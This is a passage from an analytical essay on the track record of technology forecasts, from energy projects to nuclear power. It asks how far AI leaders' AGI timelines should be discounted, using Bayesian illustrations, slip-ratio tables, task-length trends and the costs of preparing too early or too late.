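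Small repeated units are also easier to forecast than large single projects, at least in cost. Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu studied 662 energy projects in 83 countries and found that nuclear plants cost on average 102.5% more than planned, as Hurley reports for Boston University. According to Power Magazine, the nuclear plants also took 64% longer, while solar projects came in 2.2% under budget and transmission lines 3.6% under. Flyvbjerg credits modularity in Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so the crew gets practice and a mistake with one panel doesn't hold up the rest.

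Size alone doesn't explain the gap. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* describes an earlier set of projects in which hydroelectric dams averaged 1,865 megawatts and nuclear plants 987. Yet in the newer study, dams overran by only 36.7%, about a third as much as nuclear plants. Complexity may matter more. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) treats it as the main difference between projects with bad forecasts and those with better ones.

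This evidence is about the cost of building things that already work. The evidence for new inventions is much weaker. Robotaxis and chicken nuggets, for example, were both late even though each is made in small, identical units.

The evidence that forecasts err early when they depend on regulators and the public comes mainly from one case, American nuclear power. Licensing and court rulings delayed dozens of reactors in the 1970s, while chipmakers needed no such permission to shrink a transistor. But regulation did not hold up fusion and explains little of Tesla's delay. Needing approval can add years to the delay when a forecast is already too early, but these cases don't show that forecasts are accurate when no approval is needed.

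Forecasts of a technology's capabilities are usually more accurate than forecasts of its deployment. For self-driving cars, software that reads medical scans, and nuclear plants, forecasts of what the technology could do were closer to the truth than forecasts of how widely people would use it or how it would affect jobs. Deployment depends on customers, prices, workers and rival products, and the people who build a technology know less about these than about the technology itself.

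That comparison holds in three or four technologies, but in fusion and clock speeds, capability itself fell short of the forecasts. Deployment can also exceed forecasts, as it has with solar power and the revenue of AI companies, so it is safer to conclude only that deployment forecasts have larger errors, in either direction.

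## How much the record should change a forecast of advanced AI

Suppose that in December 2026 the head of an AI company says that AGI is two years away. Some people will write down 2028, and others will dismiss the date as advertising. The sceptic's argument for dismissing it has three steps:

1. AI company leaders gain money and influence if people believe that powerful AI is near.
2. Leaders with a stake in a technology have usually expected it too early.
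3. Their dates for advanced AI therefore deserve little weight.

In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in detail that journalists and policymakers should stop deferring to industry insiders, whose predictions they called "overconfident, self-serving, shifting, and conveniently vague".

### What a stake does to a forecast

Hardly anyone disputes that the leaders have a stake in AI, but it is hard to show how that affects their forecasts. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) attributes the industry's shifting dates largely to funding cycles and competition. Its examples include Legg's forecast of an even chance of AGI by 2028, Altman's of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and Hassabis's date of 2030. These dates come from different people, so they don't show that anyone moved a date to suit investors,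 and Legg has not changed his.

Narayanan and colleagues give the more specific example of Ilya Sutskever, who praised scaling (building ever larger models) while he was at OpenAI, which needed money to build them. By late 2024 he was running a start-up with far less capital, and he said the age of scaling was over. His new view suited his interests, but he may also have honestly changed his mind, since news reports that autumn described trouble with the next models at three leading developers. *AGI Hype*, an essay otherwise critical of the industry, concedes that we can analyse leaders' incentives but cannot produce evidence of their intentions.

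Defenders of technology leaders argue that the leaders know more than outsiders because they have seen unreleased models. Narayanan and colleagues reply that several companies are close to the state of the art, so this knowledge puts the leaders at most a few months ahead, which matters little in a three-year forecast. They add that universities have as much technical expertise as companies do, and that technical people tend to neglect the business and social side. This seems right for long forecasts, but a few months' advance knowledge helps a great deal in a six-month forecast. Inside knowledge can also mislead, as it did when Moore relied on an Intel memory chip that never reached the market.

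Leaders were usually too early in their forecasts for most of the technologies examined here, though not for chip features. But people without a stake in the technology often made the same mistake. Lee, a journalist, writes that he began covering self-driving cars more closely in 2017 because he too thought they were about to become a large business. Over the past 18 months of AI, outsiders expected too little progress, and their forecasts were further off than the leaders' were. However, 18 months is a short time, and the dates of the leaders' long-range forecasts have not yet arrived.

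The weakest step in the sceptic's argument is going from "these forecasts are biased" to "we should ignore them". If we know how much too early the predicted dates tend to be, we can correct for it. The sceptic's best reply is that nobody knows the size of the bias, and that a leader who would say "soon" whatever the truth was has told us nothing. How much we learn from hearing "soon" depends on how much more often leaders say it when it is true than when it is false.

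### How far one statement should move a probability

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within three years, and then hears a company leader predict that it will. The leader would make this prediction 90% of the time if AGI were going to arrive by then, and 60% of the time if it were not. Out of 1,000 such situations, AGI arrives within three years in 200, and the leader predicts it in 180 of those. The leader also predicts it in 480 of the 800 situations where it does not arrive by then. Only 180 of the 660 predictions are correct, so the listener's estimate should rise from 20% to only about 27%.

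The result depends on the gap between the two probabilities:

| Chance of saying "soon" if true | Chance of saying "soon" if false | Listener's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |

Nobody has measured these chances for real executives. Doing so would require many forecasts from the same people and a record of the times they declined to make one.

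If five leaders with the numbers in the second row all said "soon" independently, the probability would rise to about 65%. But AI leaders compete for the same investors, follow the same research and hear each other's forecasts. If all five always made the same forecast, the probability would stay at 27%.

With the same numbers, a leader who declined to say "soon" would be more informative than one who said it. Leaders would decline in 20 of the 200 situations in which AGI is near and in 320 of the 800 in which it is not, so the listener's probability should fall from 20% to about 6%. Cautious statements can be wrong too. OpenAI put significant discoveries as late as 2028 despite commercial reasons not to, and its forecast was too pessimistic.

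The first row of the table shows why distrusting a speaker is not evidence that advanced AI will arrive late. In that row, the leader is equally likely to say "soon" whether or not it is true, so the listener should ignore the statement and stay at 20%. The statement would lower the probability only if leaders were more likely to say "soon" when it was false than when it was true, which would be strange. Someone who raised their estimate to 27% because of a leader's statement, then decided the statement was worthless, should return to 20% and go lower only for a reason that concerns the technology.

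### Which past cases to compare AI with

Correcting a leader's date requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used as a guide to the new one. The corrected date depends largely on this choice. The table applies several slip ratios from earlier sections to the same forecast of "two years", made in December 2026.

| Past forecasts | Slip ratio | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features, 1992 roadmap | 0.8 to 1.0 | mid-2028 to the end of 2028 |
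| AI company leaders since 2023 | mostly 1 to 3 | end of 2028 to the end of 2032 |
| Driverless car services | 1.6 to 3.6 | early 2030 to early 2034 |
| AI scientists, 1957 to 1967 | 2 to 4 | end of 2030 to the end of 2034 |
| American nuclear capacity, 1974 forecast | above 4 | after 2034 |

The record can support either optimism or scepticism about AI, depending on whether AI is compared with chips or with nuclear fission. The reasons past forecasts failed help somewhat in choosing between these comparisons. Chip features followed a long measured trend, and companies that fell behind it lost sales. Much the same is true of AI's test scores. Nuclear capacity depended on customers' orders and electricity demand, so it is a better guide to how many firms will hand their work to AI than to what AI will be able to do.

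Lee's comparison with self-driving cars fits best where AI has to work unsupervised and mistakes have serious consequences. Such a system can look nearly finished for years while its developers work through the rare cases. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes how this could slow other kinds of AI, because developers have to wait for failures in real use to learn from them, and people may be reluctant to be test subjects in the meantime.

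A claim that AGI will arrive in two years usually implies that AI will pass the tests and do whole jobs reliably, and often that the economy will change as a result. One slip ratio is unlikely to fit all of these forecasts.

AI leaders' own recent record is a useful guide because it involves the same people, technology and incentives as the forecasts we want to correct. But it consists of only a handful of statements, mostly about the next year or so and often about work that a computer can check. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that people who forecast short, well-defined questions accurately may still do badly on long, vague ones. No forecast of AGI itself has come true, so nobody has a record of forecasting it accurately.

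It is also unclear where AI's own record begins. If it includes the forecasts of Simon and Minsky, the typical ratio rises to between 2 and 4. Unlike the recent forecasts, theirs looked ten to thirty years ahead, but Simon and Minsky had almost no measurements to work from.

The recent record therefore seems the best starting point, as long as the correction is wider for longer-range forecasts. Narayanan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that someone systematically check every AI prediction prominent insiders had made in the previous ten years. The results would be a much better basis for a correction than the few cases available now.

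### A spread of dates from "two years"

Multiplying a leader's forecast of two years by a single number gives a false impression of precision. A spread of dates is better, as in this second illustration. Both sets of percentages are invented. The first roughly follows AI leaders' recent record, with some allowance for the longer horizon, and the second is for a sceptic who thinks fusion and fission are closer comparisons.

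| Slip ratio | AGI arrives | Based on AI leaders' record | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | by the end of 2028 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 to 2 | 2029 or 2030 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 to 3 | 2031 or 2032 | 20% | 15% |
| above 3 | after 2032 | 25% | 45% |
| no arrival | never | 10% | 25% |

In the first set, the leader has a 20% chance of being right on time. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 45%, and it passes 50% around the middle of 2031. The sceptic gives AGI a 30% chance by the end of 2032. These two people disagree a great deal, but neither can treat the leader's date as settled or absurd.

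The row for "never" is needed because a slip ratio applies only if the event eventually happens. The possibility that it never happens also makes an average date meaningless, so the halfway point is the better summary.

The table also shows how to update the forecast if the date passes. If AGI has not arrived by January 2029, the first row drops out and the other four must be rescaled to add up to 100%. In the first set, the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 falls from 65% to 56% (45 out of the remaining 80), and the chance of never rises from 10% to 12.5%. A missed date is thus evidence that the technology is harder than expected, whatever the speaker's motives were. The evidence from one miss is weak, but it is no longer weak after eleven years of misses like Musk's.

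### Trends that anyone can check

Some forecasts of AI don't depend on a leader's word. Sarma and colleagues rated the robustness of the signals that people use to judge when AGI might arrive. Robustness here means how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts AGI. They rated investment and trends in computing power high, and specific dates and forecasts of economic effects low. But investment may be less independent than their rating suggests, because investors listen to the leaders, an objection Gilinsky raised about fusion.

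The length of the tasks that AI can complete is one of the more useful trends. According to Sarma and colleagues, it has doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Todd, AI could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time in April 2026. A month of work is about 160 hours, or 53 times as long, which takes between five and six doublings. AI would reach month-long tasks in about August 2029 if the length doubled every seven months, or in about March 2028 if it doubled every four.

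Anyone can dispute this calculation without having an opinion of Altman or Amodei. The doubling time could change, the test tasks could be tidier than real work, and the ability to complete a month-long software task is not AGI. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, which puts the date at the end of 2029 if progress continues at its long-run rate, advises against extending the trend much beyond one month of work. By then AI may be automating much of AI research, which would speed up progress, while growth in computing power might slow around 2030.

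Forecasters can also misread trends. Todd says he used to treat a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as small. He now thinks it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. He thinks this mistake was one reason his early forecasts were too slow.

### Do warnings of danger count as admissions?

People usually give more weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interest. If a tobacco company had announced that cigarettes were deadly, its customers would have had good reason to believe it. Several AI leaders say that their products might one day kill everyone, which also seems to go against their commercial interest.

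Critics reply that these warnings are a sales pitch. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that they present the insiders' own work as supremely important and worth enormous investment. Serazio's argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) is milder. He accepts that the danger may be real and the fear sincere, but thinks that a warning advertises the product's power whether or not the speaker intends it to, because customers who believe that AI could end civilisation will also believe that it can handle everyday tasks.

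*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives good evidence that the warnings are not a marketing plan. Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more.

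The survey is especially persuasive because these researchers were worried even though they expected slow progress and company forecasts had not swayed them. They estimated that AI would first solve a Millennium-type problem in about 30 years.

But sincere forecasts can be wrong, as General Electric's were about reactor prices. Alexander's evidence is mostly about whether AI is dangerous and whether the people who say so mean it, and it has little bearing on when AGI will arrive. A leader who warns that AI could kill everyone by 2030 is assuming that AI will be extremely powerful by then, which is also what investors want to hear. The warning therefore deserves no more weight as evidence about dates than an ordinary boast from the same person. A forecast would deserve more weight if a leader told investors that the technology would be late, because that would go against the leader's own interests.

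### If organisations set the pace

A leader who correctly forecasts when AI will be able to do something may still be wrong about when it will have a large effect. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will.

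Kapoor and colleagues place this view on a chart whose two axes show how seriously people take AI's potential and the obstacles to its use. Many AI executives, and some of their fiercest critics, take the potential seriously but the obstacles much less so, because they assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine will overcome them. Defenders of existing professions and rules do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues say that too few people take both seriously.

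Medicine is their main example. AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They then ask whether regulators can speed up trials without making them less safe. Their position therefore doesn't imply a fixed delay, and a slip ratio for medical benefits would depend partly on what governments do.

The record of past forecasts supports fairly well the view that wide use of AI trails its abilities by years, as it has with robotaxis and radiology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add the case of Kokotajlo, who in 2021 published a forecast of the years up to 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about its social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, which he has conceded. He is only one forecaster, and they had debated him, but he did much worse on society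 than on technology even though he had no product to sell.

Sarma and colleagues report one serious objection, that past technologies are a poor guide to advanced AI. On this view, electricity could not install itself, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might learn a job in the workplace and solve the problems that delay its own adoption. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone forecast, which is some evidence that adoption can be quick, although buying AI is easier than reorganising a hospital around it.

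The other objection is that some dangers don't need wide adoption. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, the danger begins when that person gets access to it, even if most firms haven't changed how they work. Progress inside a laboratory could also be far ahead of what the public can see. Slow adoption by organisations is therefore a good reason to expect later changes in employment or GDP, but a poor reason to expect later misuse.

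Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that progress on AI research will be as fast as test scores suggest, because most tests use tasks whose results are easy to verify. In their first trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had written. The researchers plan to repeat the trial with newer models, and at AI's present rate of improvement, this early result may not hold for long.

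### What a wrong date costs

Someone preparing for the risks of AI needs to know how likely a forecast date is to be wrong and what happens if it is. If advanced AI comes sooner than expected, governments may have no tests for dangerous abilities, no safeguards and nobody who understands the systems. If it comes later, they will have spent money early on testing and expertise, much of which would be useful anyway. Many people therefore conclude that it is safer to plan for the early date.

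Suppose, for example, that a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million if AGI arrived before the end of 2030. It is worth buying if the chance of that is above 10%. In the invented table of dates, someone who relies on the AI leaders' record puts the chance at 45%, and the sceptic puts it at 15%. Both should buy the precaution, even though they disagree about the leader's honesty.

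Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning can justify almost any spending if the imagined loss is large enough. The harms of preparing too early are easy to overlook. Strict rules may favour big companies that can afford lawyers, block useful research, or take money from existing problems, and nobody can count the inventions that a premature rule prevented. False alarms also reduce trust. Jones complains that after years of exaggerated claims, the public no longer knows what to believe, which would be a serious problem if a later warning were correct.

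Acting on a forecast that proves too early can also do harm that is slow to repair, as following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have done. The amount of harm depends heavily on how easily people can undo the action. Hiring a few experts to test new models is much easier to reverse than closing a medical speciality to new entrants.

Sarma and colleagues suggest tying different precautions to different events instead of to a single date for AGI. Measures against dangerous abilities should depend on what the most advanced models can do in tests, and should be planned for the earlier of the plausible dates. Help for workers can depend on what happens to jobs and wages, so it relies less on executives' optimistic forecasts of how fast AI will spread. But new unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up, so preparation has to begin well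 before job losses appear in the statistics.
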